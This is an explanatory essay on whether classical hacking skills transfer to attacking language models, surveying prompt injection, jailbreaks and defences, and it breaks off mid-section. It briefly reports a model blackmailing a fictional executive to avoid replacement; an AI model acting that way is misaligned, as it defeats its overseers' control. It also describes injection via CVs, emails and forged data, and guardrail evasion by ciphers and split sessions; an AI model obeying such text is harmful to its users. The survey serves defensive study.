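# Which classical hacking skills transfer to attacking language models

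## The target, the three skills and what transfer would mean

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding assistants and office software, and try to limit what the models will do. For example, they try to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, or an email assistant from forwarding its user's messages to strangers. Attacking a language model means getting past such limits, usually by writing text. Some attackers act without the owner's consent, while others have consent and look for weaknesses to repair, which the industry calls red teaming.

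The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises by way of computer security, and many of the people who red team language models come from that field too. It is less clear how much of their older skill transfers. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that red teaming a chatbot might involve no hacking in the older sense, and that some experts thought it closer to stress testing. How much transfers affects whom a company should hire to test its models. It may also help show whether the models' flaws resemble software bugs, the weaknesses that con artists find in people, or neither.

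### One sequence of tokens

A chatbot's screen shows a conversation between two parties, but software converts all the text into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) before the model receives it. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a software library that runs language models, describes how the library converts a developer's list of messages into one string. Each message has a role, such as system, user or assistant. The library often adds special marker tokens to show who is speaking, and can add a last marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

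The model's input is a single sequence that usually starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's text. Any web page or email the application fetches goes into the same sequence, so a stranger's sentence on a web page reaches the model by the same channel as the developer's instructions. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model has no separate "data" and "instructions" inside it, only the next token.

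Developers do try to teach models the difference. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to rank the system's instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. On one test of conflicts between developer and user, extra training of this sort raised a small model's score from 0.83 to 0.95. The training strengthens a learned tendency, but some failures remain. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

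*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some direct evidence on why the labels are weak. The researchers trained small classifiers to read a text's role from the model's internal activity, using identical text under every label so that the classifiers could learn only what the label itself does. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening, which included the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. With correct labels, the classifiers gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as the user's, the average was still 85%, so how the text sounded outweighed its label. The gardening conversation is a case study of one open model, though the researchers report a similar pattern in others.

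### What stands in the way

The innermost defence is training. After a model has learned from raw text, its developer trains it further on example answers and human preferences, partly so that it will decline certain requests. There may also be guardrails around the model. These filters, often trained classifiers themselves, check what goes in or comes out and can end the exchange. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can defeat these filters too, and that a filter may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

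The application sits outside both and determines which data the model can read, which tools it can use, and with whose permissions. A model that can read data and take actions through tools is an agent, and it can do harm well beyond producing bad text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider controls, and a means of sending information out. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of cases Willison has collected, usually by blocking the means of sending information out, but the fixes left the model just as likely to follow instructions in outside content.

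"Beating a model's defences" can mean quite different things. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer out of a bare chatbot has beaten only its training. Stealing files through an email assistant may also require getting past a filter, or the attacker may have found an application that gave its model far more access than the job required.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. As a trivial example, a company might train its chatbot never to swear, and a user might get it to swear anyway by asking for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate.

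Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker is again the user. OpenAI illustrates the underlying conflict with a maths tutor. The developer has told the model to help without giving answers away, but when a student asks for just the answer to a quadratic equation, the model supplies it. The model has failed by following the student's instruction over the developer's, even though its output is safe. The student's polite request is hardly an attack, but direct injection exploits the same failure.

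An indirect injection arrives inside a document, an email or a web page. David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system directly, but the recruiter gets a corrupted score. NIST points out that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the model's user.

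People use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. NIST classes jailbreaking as a kind of direct attack and notes that an injected jailbreak can override a system prompt, so one message may be both. Willison, who coined "prompt injection", wants the terms kept apart because developers who think injection means embarrassing a chatbot will conclude that it doesn't concern them. The distinction is also useful here because jailbreaking has to overcome a model's training to refuse, which resembles persuasion, while injection exploits a program's failure to check who is giving the instructions, which resembles a security bug. These are only resemblances so far, but they suggest that different backgrounds might help with different attacks.

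### Three trades

Web exploitation means finding and using flaws in web applications. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve professional security testers, half of whom worked mainly on the web. A typical test takes one or two people five to ten days. The tester explores the application through a proxy, a program that sits between browser and server and displays the requests and responses. The tester looks for parameters that seem odd and features that are hard to build safely, such as file uploads. Most of the effort goes into testing permissions. The tester gets an account in each group of users, logs in as one person and tries to fetch another's data. If the access rules aren't documented, the tester works them out by probing. One interviewee described "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy", and the interviewees generally attributed such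 intuition to experience. This work trains testers to list every way in and to ask, for each one, who controls the input and what the program will let it do.

Reverse engineering means working out how a system functions from its behaviour or its compiled code, without the design documents. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, watched sixteen experienced practitioners reconstruct their own work. The practitioners began with an overview, commonly by listing the program's readable text and its calls to the operating system. They then scanned promising parts for familiar patterns, and finally ran experiments to test specific guesses, using the results to return to scanning. One participant started a program and saw a notice that the free version had limited features, but found nowhere to type an access code. He reasoned that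 the program must be checking the licence over the web, and searched the code for the words of the notice, expecting to find the check nearby. Much of reverse engineering consists of guessing a hidden rule from something visible and then finding an easy way to test the guess.

Social engineering means getting people to give access or information by deception or pressure. The evidence on its daily practice is thinner, since Happe and Cito excluded people who make most of their living from it. They encountered it as part of long covert exercises against whole companies, which occupy three or four people for thirty days or more. The team picks out employees who might let it in. Once inside, it studies how the company works so that its own activity will look ordinary. Testers avoid fully automated tools when the target is a person, partly for fear of detection and partly from ethical qualms.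 The work centres on the pretext, a cover story that gives the target a reason to comply, and on the habit of watching for doubt and adjusting the story. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes a similar habit among people who attack language models, who back off when they sense a refusal coming and press on when they sense that the model is close to complying. This account comes from practitioners and does not establish whether they learned the habit on people or on models.

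The three skills overlap. A web tester who infers undocumented access rules is doing a kind of reverse engineering, and two of Happe and Cito's six web specialists listed social engineering as a second field. If someone with more than one of these skills does well at attacking a chatbot, it will be hard to tell which skill was responsible.

### What "transfer" could mean

A skill predicts success against language models if knowing how good people are at it helps forecast how often their attacks will work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that work or the share of goals reached within a fixed number of attempts. Suppose 60 of 100 experienced web testers break a certain chatbot within an hour, compared with 30 of 100 people with no security background. Web exploitation skill would then predict success against that chatbot within that time limit.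 The target and time limit matter because no skill predicts success when everyone breaks the target or no one does.

Saying that a hacking skill "transfers" to attacking language models can mean any of three things. The first is that people who have the skill do better at it than people who don't. The second is that they do better because of the skill, rather than because of general ability or hours of practice. The third is that they exploit the same kind of flaw they learned on.

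The invented figures support the claim about performance but don't settle the other two. The web testers may also play with chatbots in their spare time. If we compared only people with equal hours on chatbots and equal scores on a test of general reasoning, the 30-point gap might shrink to five points. Most of the apparent transfer would then have been practice on chatbots.

Even if the whole gap survives, the claim about kind does not follow. Web testing also teaches people to keep notes, change one thing at a time and persist through repeated failures, and these habits help with nearly any difficult system. A reverse engineer would probably work out the rules of an unfamiliar card game quickly, but that would not show that the game is like compiled code. The absence of a gap would not show that a flaw is of an unfamiliar kind either, because specialists may have no edge on a familiar kind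 of flaw if exploiting it takes one sentence of plain English.

Familiarity with older flaws may even mislead. David C reports that many colleagues with web-security experience assume prompt injection is conceptually like SQL injection, an old web flaw in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command, and argues that this assumption can undermine their defences. This is one expert's impression from conversations, and it concerns defence rather than attack, but it suggests that skilled people can hold a disputed view of the flaw. Understanding prompt injection requires studying whether fixes for software bugs work on it, whether tactics that influence people also work on models, and what happens inside the models, as Ye and colleagues tried to find out.

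### What a good study would measure

An ideal study would use practical tasks to score each participant separately on web exploitation, reverse engineering and social engineering. It would also record general ability and hours spent with language models, and it would include people with none of the three skills. Everyone would get the same time against the same targets: a bare chatbot, a chatbot behind guardrails, and an agent with tools and private data. Graders would not know whose attempts they were marking. To settle whether learning a skill makes people better at attacking models, researchers would assign the training at random, teaching web exploitation to some beginners and social engineering to others, and then test them all on models.

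The available evidence is more indirect than that. Studies that record their attackers' expertise at all tend to record experience with jailbreaking. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a large test of guardrails, applicants described themselves as new, as part-time or hobbyist jailbreakers, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters (people who earn their living from rewards for reported flaws). Most of the 405 people invited had jailbroken models before, but those categories don't show how many could also reverse-engineer a program.

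*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) comes closer to a measurement. Its 92 participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10 and then tried to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, a long-obsolete model. The 46 who rated themselves higher, the "experts", generally got more detailed answers and more successes than the 46 "novices". Part of the difference was that the experts knew more about what would fail. Only 11 of them put the forbidden request to the model directly, compared with 39 novices, and every such attempt failed. But the novices invented more varied approaches than the experts did, and everyone who disguised the request as a way of protecting people succeeded at least once. The expertise here was knowledge of the target, so the result supports the value of practice on models but provides no evidence about classical skills.

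Practitioners' views on who is needed require similar care. NVIDIA holds that security red teaming, which looks for things like stolen data, typically requires people with a traditional security background, while testing for unwanted content needs support from ethics or legal teams. Its stated reason is that these people can use the findings and judge their impact, which is a different job from breaking the model. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed people who attack language models, and the interviewees explained their own work with words like "intuition", "alchemy" and "magic". Such knowledge is hard to describe on an application form, and a self-rating from 1 to 10 will capture it only roughly.

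## The case that it is ordinary application security

Prompt injection looks familiar to a web tester. A program puts a stranger's text next to its own instructions, and some component treats that text as instructions too. The stranger then gets the program to do things that only the program has permission to do. Web applications have had this problem for nearly thirty years. If language models have a new version of it, web exploitation should be the skill that transfers best, and the kind of engineering that worked before should eventually fix the flaws.

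*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" because of an "obvious parallel" with SQL injection. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early language model, abandoned a translation task because the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else.

### A login form and an inbox

A login page has to look up the name that a visitor types. A careless programmer builds the query, which is the command that the program sends to the database, by joining pieces of text:

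`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

If the visitor types maria, the database receives `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'maria'` and returns Maria's record. The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. If a visitor types a quotation mark as well, the database treats the name as finished and reads whatever comes next as more of the command. In Willison's version of the example, the rest of the "name" is a command to delete the whole table of users. The resulting command is valid, so the database is working correctly when it runs it. The programmer made the mistake by letting a visitor write part of the command.

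The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The programmer writes `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?` and sends the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so it treats a quotation mark in the name as ordinary text, and nobody has to recognise a malicious name. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) credits this separation of command and data, rather than better detection of malicious queries, with solving SQL injection.

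In an assistant that summarises email, the developer writes an instruction to summarise the message below, and the program adds the text of the message, joining the two just as the login page did. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens. If a stranger's message includes a sentence asking for the user's latest bank statement to be sent to an outside address, the model sometimes acts on that sentence as if it were part of the developer's instruction.

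The damage depends on what the application can do. If it can only display text, the user gets a strange summary, perhaps with a malicious link in it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses the malicious link case as its introductory example. If the application can search the mailbox and send messages, the assistant sends out the bank statement. The stranger has no access to the mailbox and relies on the assistant's. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning one with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

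Prompt injection also resembles attacks older than SQL injection. In the buffer overflows of the 1990s, an attacker's data overwrote memory that controlled a program, which let the attacker take over the program. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) classes prompt injection with both instruction injection and confused-deputy attacks, and cites an attack method called HOUYI, whose inventors were inspired by SQL injection. This is a documented transfer of an idea, though it doesn't show that people who are good at SQL injection are good at prompt injection.

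### Where the damage comes from

The second half of the argument concerns the application around the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that answer questions by querying a database. The model turns a visitor's plain-language request into SQL, and connecting software runs it. In the example, the chatbot's database account can read every table and run any kind of statement, so an outsider with no database access can get a harmful query run by asking for it in ordinary English. This is SQL injection through a model, and part of the remedy is the long-standing practice of giving the application's account fewer permissions.

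An ordinary SQL injection mostly does its harm inside the database. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, where the harm depends on the application's privileges and on the tools connected to it. The same hidden sentence might do nothing in one product and run code in another. A tester has to study the product to know which will happen, and studying products is already part of a web tester's job.

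The most extensive practical support comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that attacks on whole systems often worked better than attacks on the model alone. In one operation, the testers used prompt injection to find the names of internal functions, planted a second injection to make the system write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the injections by hand. In their experience, such basic techniques often worked as well as attacks computed from the model's internals, and sometimes better.

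In another of their cases, an AI product for processing video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool. A malicious video file could make the server send requests to internal addresses that the attacker couldn't reach directly, a well-known web flaw called server-side request forgery. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The attack didn't involve tricking the model, and a web tester who had never used a chatbot could have found the flaw. But the paper is a set of lessons and selected cases, and it doesn't report how many of the team's findings were conventional flaws like this one or compare testers with different backgrounds.

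### Joey Melo and the Pangea contest

Joey Melo was a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, when he entered a contest in March 2025 run by Pangea, which sold guardrails for AI applications. *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory* (Shikarpur, 2025) gives the company's account. Players tried to get a secret phrase out of a chatbot that supervised a virtual escape room. The contest had eleven levels in three rooms, and shorter prompts scored higher. The first room relied mostly on the system prompt and the model's own training. The second added measures such as redacting known attack phrases and blocking some outputs. More than 1,000 people sent over 329,000 prompts, and Melo had the top score in every room. Pangea hired him that June to attack AI systems.

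Some of Melo's method comes straight from penetration testing. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, he describes starting with enumeration, which means finding out what a system is and can do before attacking it. He asks a chatbot about its role and compares what it can't answer with what it refuses to answer. In the contest's first room, he tried to extract the system prompt, which contained the phrase, instead of asking for the phrase. He told SecurityWeek that his penetration testing knowledge and mindset "were very helpful". He also said he had been teaching himself about AI in his spare time and spent the whole month of the contest "laser focused" on it, so the interview gives at least two other explanations for his win.

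In *What an AI red teamer thinks about the breakability of today’s LLMs*, IT Brew asked Melo whether an English major could now be an ethical hacker. Melo replied that natural language had made the field more accessible, because an attacker no longer needs long experience with computers to understand what is going on in the background. He thought classical hackers stand apart because they know what impact a break can have.

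He gave Pangea the example of an attacker who gets a shop's chatbot to offer a $1,000 television for $100. The wrong price may only appear on the attacker's screen, or the chatbot may have created an authorised price on the server, in which case the shop has to honour it or explain why it won't. Telling these apart requires knowledge of how online shops work. Similarly, if a chatbot reveals its software version and internal network address, most people would learn nothing useful, but a penetration tester would know what to try next.

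This is a more modest claim than "hackers are better at breaking models", and the contest didn't test it. Players earned points for extracting a phrase in few tokens. The chatbot had no shop behind it, so understanding how a shop works couldn't raise a player's score. Melo's win is evidence, from one person, that a penetration tester can become very good at getting past a model's defences, but the advantage he claims is in what comes after that.

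The contest's other figures are also weak evidence about skill. Only 108 players reached the second room and 86 the third. Most of the drop came in the first room, where the defences were weakest, and four out of five players who got through it also got through the second. Shikarpur takes the drop as evidence that stronger defences require increasing sophistication, but casual players losing interest would produce the same pattern. Pangea's account does not give the backgrounds of the other entrants.

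OffSec, a company that certifies penetration testers, takes a similar view. *OSCP to OSAI* (2026) claims that testers' skills in reconnaissance, exploitation and report writing all carry over to AI systems, and that holders of OffSec's best-known certificate need another 50 to 100 hours of study. This is weak evidence, because OffSec sells the course. However, OffSec also says that testers have to change how they confirm and report a finding, because the same input may work on one attempt and fail on the next. It calls this move from predictable to probabilistic systems the biggest mental shift.

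### Why there is no parameterised query for prompts

The main objection comes from David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who accepts that prompt injection looks like SQL injection at first. But parameterised queries work because a database processes commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. Training a model to prefer the developer's instructions, or marking which part of the input is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that the risk may never go away as it did with SQL injection.

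In his 2022 post, Willison wished for a version of GPT-3 that took instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already did, and that attacks through the data input still worked. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), written four days later, Willison said he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea" how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing design of language models.

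*SecPO* (2026) trains models with a separate message type for untrusted data, and the surrounding software keeps the data inside that message. But attackers can still write text that imitates the end of the message, and the model may act as though the message had ended.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how loosely models read such boundaries. Applications often pass data to a model in JSON, which uses punctuation to separate, say, an email's sender from its body. The researchers put fake structure inside the body so that a second email, from a sender of the attacker's choice, seemed to begin there. An ordinary parser ignores fake structure unless the punctuation is exactly right. But when the quotation marks had been neutralised in the standard way, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still returned the attacker's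 data in 31% to 43% of cases. With GPT-5.2, look-alike punctuation and even unrelated symbols worked about as well.

This is why the older remedy of cleaning the input fails here. A programmer cleaning input for a database knows which characters matter, but almost any character might matter to a model. When Choi and colleagues stripped out everything that had worked in the attack, it succeeded at most 3% of the time on JSON, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. The cleaning also damaged web addresses and file paths, which are common in real data.

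Some papers have also tried to prove that the problem is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that, like current ones, represent instructions and data in the same way and don't enforce a separation. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related result for wrappers, defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. This result covers only wrappers that change similar prompts in similar ways and leave every safe prompt unchanged, so it doesn't apply to a filter that can refuse a prompt. Neither result rules out a safe model of a different kind, or a safe application built around an unsafe model.

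David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, for example by making it check every request against the permissions of whoever made it. A model can't reliably identify who made a request. The application should therefore assume that an attacker may control the model, and it should limit what the model can do with ordinary software that an attacker can't manipulate with words. He likes the rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have no more privileges than the stranger.

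His objection to the comparison with SQL injection leaves most of the application-security view intact, since security engineers already limit privileges and log failed requests. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a similar position, using the SQL analogy to describe attacks but rejecting it as a guide to stopping them.

### Building the boundary outside the model

The program around a model may be able to separate instructions from data when the model can't. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

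The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer-service bot built this way could send someone a link to their last order, and no text in the order could affect the model. A looser design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email one fixed address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, though it can still change what the email says.

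Other designs use two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them, so the privileged model can order a message sent to "the address found in the document" without seeing the address. CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, extends this design by having the privileged model write a short program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity, a term from conventional security. Untrusted data may influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch.

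A further layer tracks where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. Before any consequential action, it checks the labels against a written policy. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. With the policy checks off, every design tested let some attacks through.

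So designs of this kind do stop a great deal, and the open question is what they cost. Choi and colleagues ran their forged data against several defences on AgentDojo, all with GPT-5.2. Conventional injected instructions were hardly a threat any more, succeeding in 0.2% of attempts even with no defence beyond the model's own training. The forged data was a different matter:

| Defence added to the agent | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
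|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on genuine data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Forged data gets past many defences because the agent still carries out the user's task as planned, but with false information. Only strict tracking stopped this completely, and the agent then failed at nearly two-thirds of its ordinary work. Filters can also impair ordinary work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the share of tasks that one model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

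Strict separation may not always reduce task completion this much. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent whose data tracking comes with computer-checked proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of harmless tasks, against 67% for CaMeL without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. With only sixteen tasks, the gap between the first two is within the margin of error. The new agent outperforms CaMeL with policy checks partly because its plan can explicitly mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted. Across three models, attacks on the new agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. However, these were the benchmark's standard injections, not the forged data that caused problems for the other designs.

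Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label could help, because the user had asked the agent to act on whatever the file contained. Blocking all such files stops the attack, but then the agent can't pay bills from a file. Garby and colleagues note that several independent systems have failed on similar cases, and call this the semantic limit of such defences.

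Researchers examining CaMeL found mistakes in its tracking, including a type of leak that computer scientists described decades ago. Choi and colleagues found another bug, in which data lost its untrusted label as it left the quarantined model. These are ordinary software bugs that developers can fix by correcting the code. Once developers move the boundary out of the model, a conventional security researcher knows how to look for some of the remaining weaknesses.

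### Can it be patched?

Whether an attack on a language model is an ordinary application security problem depends on which part of the system failed. An outdated video tool needs an update, and a chatbot with too much database access needs an account with fewer permissions. There is no equivalent fix for a model that follows instructions from an untrusted source. Its developer can train it to do so less often, and the application's developer can limit the consequences. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

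A flaw can be hard to patch and still be an ordinary security problem. Engineers spent decades adding partial defences against buffer overflows without fully solving the problem, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course, "not eliminated entirely" but largely under control. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave other security problems. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that web applications still had trouble with logins and access control after parameterised queries had become universal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) predicts that false data could still mislead an agent that ignored every outside instruction, and Choi and colleagues later demonstrated this.

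Attacks on language models also differ from SQL injection in a deeper way. A name typed into a login form should never change the command, so a programmer can state that rule once and have the database enforce it. No such rule covers email, because whether text counts as an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and sometimes the user hasn't decided. If a user asks an assistant to deal with the morning's messages, and a colleague has asked to move a meeting to three o'clock, the assistant should act on that request. The same request from a stranger might be an attack. Part of the boundary that engineers would like to enforce is therefore incompletely specified as well as missing from the model.

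The application-security view is strongest where a model has tools and private data, because the permissions and data flows around it are conventional software. If the view is right, web testers should be good at finding those weaknesses and judging their impact. That fits what Melo and Microsoft's testers report, although none of these sources compares web testers with anyone else. The view is much less useful for a chatbot with no tools or private data that gives out a forbidden recipe. The person who asks for the recipe is the one who receives it, and the harm is in the text itself, so there is no untrusted third-party data to isolate and no permission to remove.

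## The case that it is persuasion

When a chatbot has no tools or private data, often its only defense against a request for forbidden instructions is its trained tendency to decline. The attacker has to find wording that gets a different reply. Con artists use many of the tactics that work, such as giving a false identity, offering a sympathetic reason, or making a small request before a large one. On the persuasion view, these tactics work because models trained on human writing have picked up human weaknesses, so people who are good at persuading others should be good at attacking models.

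### From human writing to human weaknesses

The argument needs four premises:

1. Human writing records how people respond to flattery, authority, guilt and urgency, and a model that learns to predict the writing learns those responses.
2. Further training turns the model into a helpful conversational character that still draws on them.
3. These responses affect whether the model refuses a request.
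4. Someone skilled at putting such pressures on people can put them on a model.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) argues that models absorb patterns of social influence from their training text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) measures something close to this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back in, and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then wrote messages in which a user reports taking some Tylenol and asks for advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, so the patterns were tracking more than emotional vocabulary. The researchers point out that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

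They compare the assistant to a character played by a method actor. Developers specify how the character should behave but can't cover every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people. That supports the second premise. But although the emotion patterns came from the initial training, later training changed when they became active, so developers may be able to reduce an inherited weakness or make it worse. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices.

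The evidence on refusals is thinner. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern in an early version of the model, it blackmailed a fictional executive more often than its usual rate of 22%. Strengthening "calm" had the opposite effect. So the patterns can change the model's behaviour, but the researchers altered its internal activity directly, which a chat user can't do, and blackmail is different from answering a forbidden question. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes experiments at the Wharton School that test persuasion tactics on models more directly.

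Some results look like inherited weakness but have another possible explanation. Markovic (2026), in *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reports that training models to imitate drunken writing made them easier to jailbreak and worse at keeping confidences. The models may have learned drunken indiscretion along with the style, or perhaps many kinds of further training weaken refusals. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes a paper in which harmless training on maths or code, which has no obvious link to indiscretion, also made reasoning models more compliant with harmful requests.

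The fourth premise is the one that matters for hiring, and the evidence for it comes mostly from individual careers.

### Valen Tagliabue

Jamie Bartlett profiled the jailbreaker Valen Tagliabue in the Guardian in April 2026. Tagliabue's background is in psychology and cognitive science, not hacking, and the methods in the profile come from psychology and advertising. These methods have been successful. *Constitutional Classifiers* records that in February 2025 Tagliabue was the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's public guardrail test. If attacking a model is a matter of persuasion, someone with this background should do well at it.

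By now, though, Tagliabue also knows a lot about the technical side. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) tested whether models' stated preferences match their choices. Tagliabue designed and implemented the experiments, in which a model explored four virtual rooms and chose which letters to read, sometimes at a cost. The software included a Python program that managed the model's actions and a web page for watching them live. The study came out seven months after the Anthropic test, so it doesn't show how much of this Tagliabue knew at the time of the test.

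That test also involved more than persuasion. The most successful strategies included role-play, but also using ciphers to hide the answer from the output filter and replacing harmful words with innocuous ones. Anthropic doesn't say which of these Tagliabue used.

So a person can become very good at attacking language models without starting as a hacker. It is less clear that knowledge of human weakness was the reason, because training in psychology also teaches people to form a hypothesis, vary one thing and compare the results. Those skills would help even against a machine with no human traits.

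Bartlett also claims more generally that jailbreakers exploit no specific flaw and instead work on the model's language. This seems right in that there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. But some attacks, such as ciphers, work on the model's language without using persuasion.

### How a model differs from a human target

Suppose a social engineer who normally telephones company help desks turns to a chatbot. The situation changes in several ways:

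| | Help-desk worker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between attempts | Remembers an odd call and may warn colleagues | Starts each conversation afresh, unless the product stores memories |
| Cost of a failed attempt | The cover story is spoiled, and someone may investigate | Often only the time taken, though the provider may flag the account |
| Suspicion | Can pause, call back or ask a manager | Can refuse, but usually has to decide alone from the text |
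| Fatigue | Gets careless late in a shift | Doesn't tire, though very long conversations can derail it |
| Stake in the outcome | Could lose a job | Has no job to lose |
| Rehearsal | Only on other people | On the same model, as often as access allows |

Most of these differences help the attacker, but they also make the social engineer's skill less valuable, because much of that skill consists of getting things right the first time. If an expert's attempts on some chatbot succeeded 20% of the time and a beginner's 5%, the expert would be four times as likely to succeed with one attempt each. With 60 independent attempts each, the beginner's chance of succeeding at least once would rise to about 95% and the expert's to nearly 100%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may never work and attackers learn as they go, but easy retries still narrow the gap.

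Memory is the clearest case. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on criminals' prompt logs, which the security group Talos had read. The criminals got past guardrails partly by dividing a malicious job among separate sessions, so no single conversation contained all of it. To do the same with people, they would need a series of employees who never talked to each other.

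People's greatest advantage over models may be suspicion. Schneier and Raghavan describe an "interruption reflex" that makes a person stop and reconsider when something feels off. A fast-food worker faced with a strange demand can ask the boss, while a model tends to make the decision itself. Providers can partly make up for this. Anthropic notes that in ordinary use, unlike in its public test, it could monitor people who repeatedly set off its filters and update the filters in response, so failed attempts would have some consequences for those people.

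Rehearsal has limits as well. In the public test, an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker seeking a dangerous recipe would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Rehearsing is easier for an attacker planting an injection in someone else's email, because a stolen file is easy to recognise and the attacker can practise on a private account before sending anything.

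A model can behave as though it had a stake in the outcome. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model played an email assistant about to be replaced, and its "desperate" pattern grew stronger as it reasoned about how little time was left. An attacker might invent such a stake for a model, whereas a help-desk worker already has real ones.

### What a con artist could reuse

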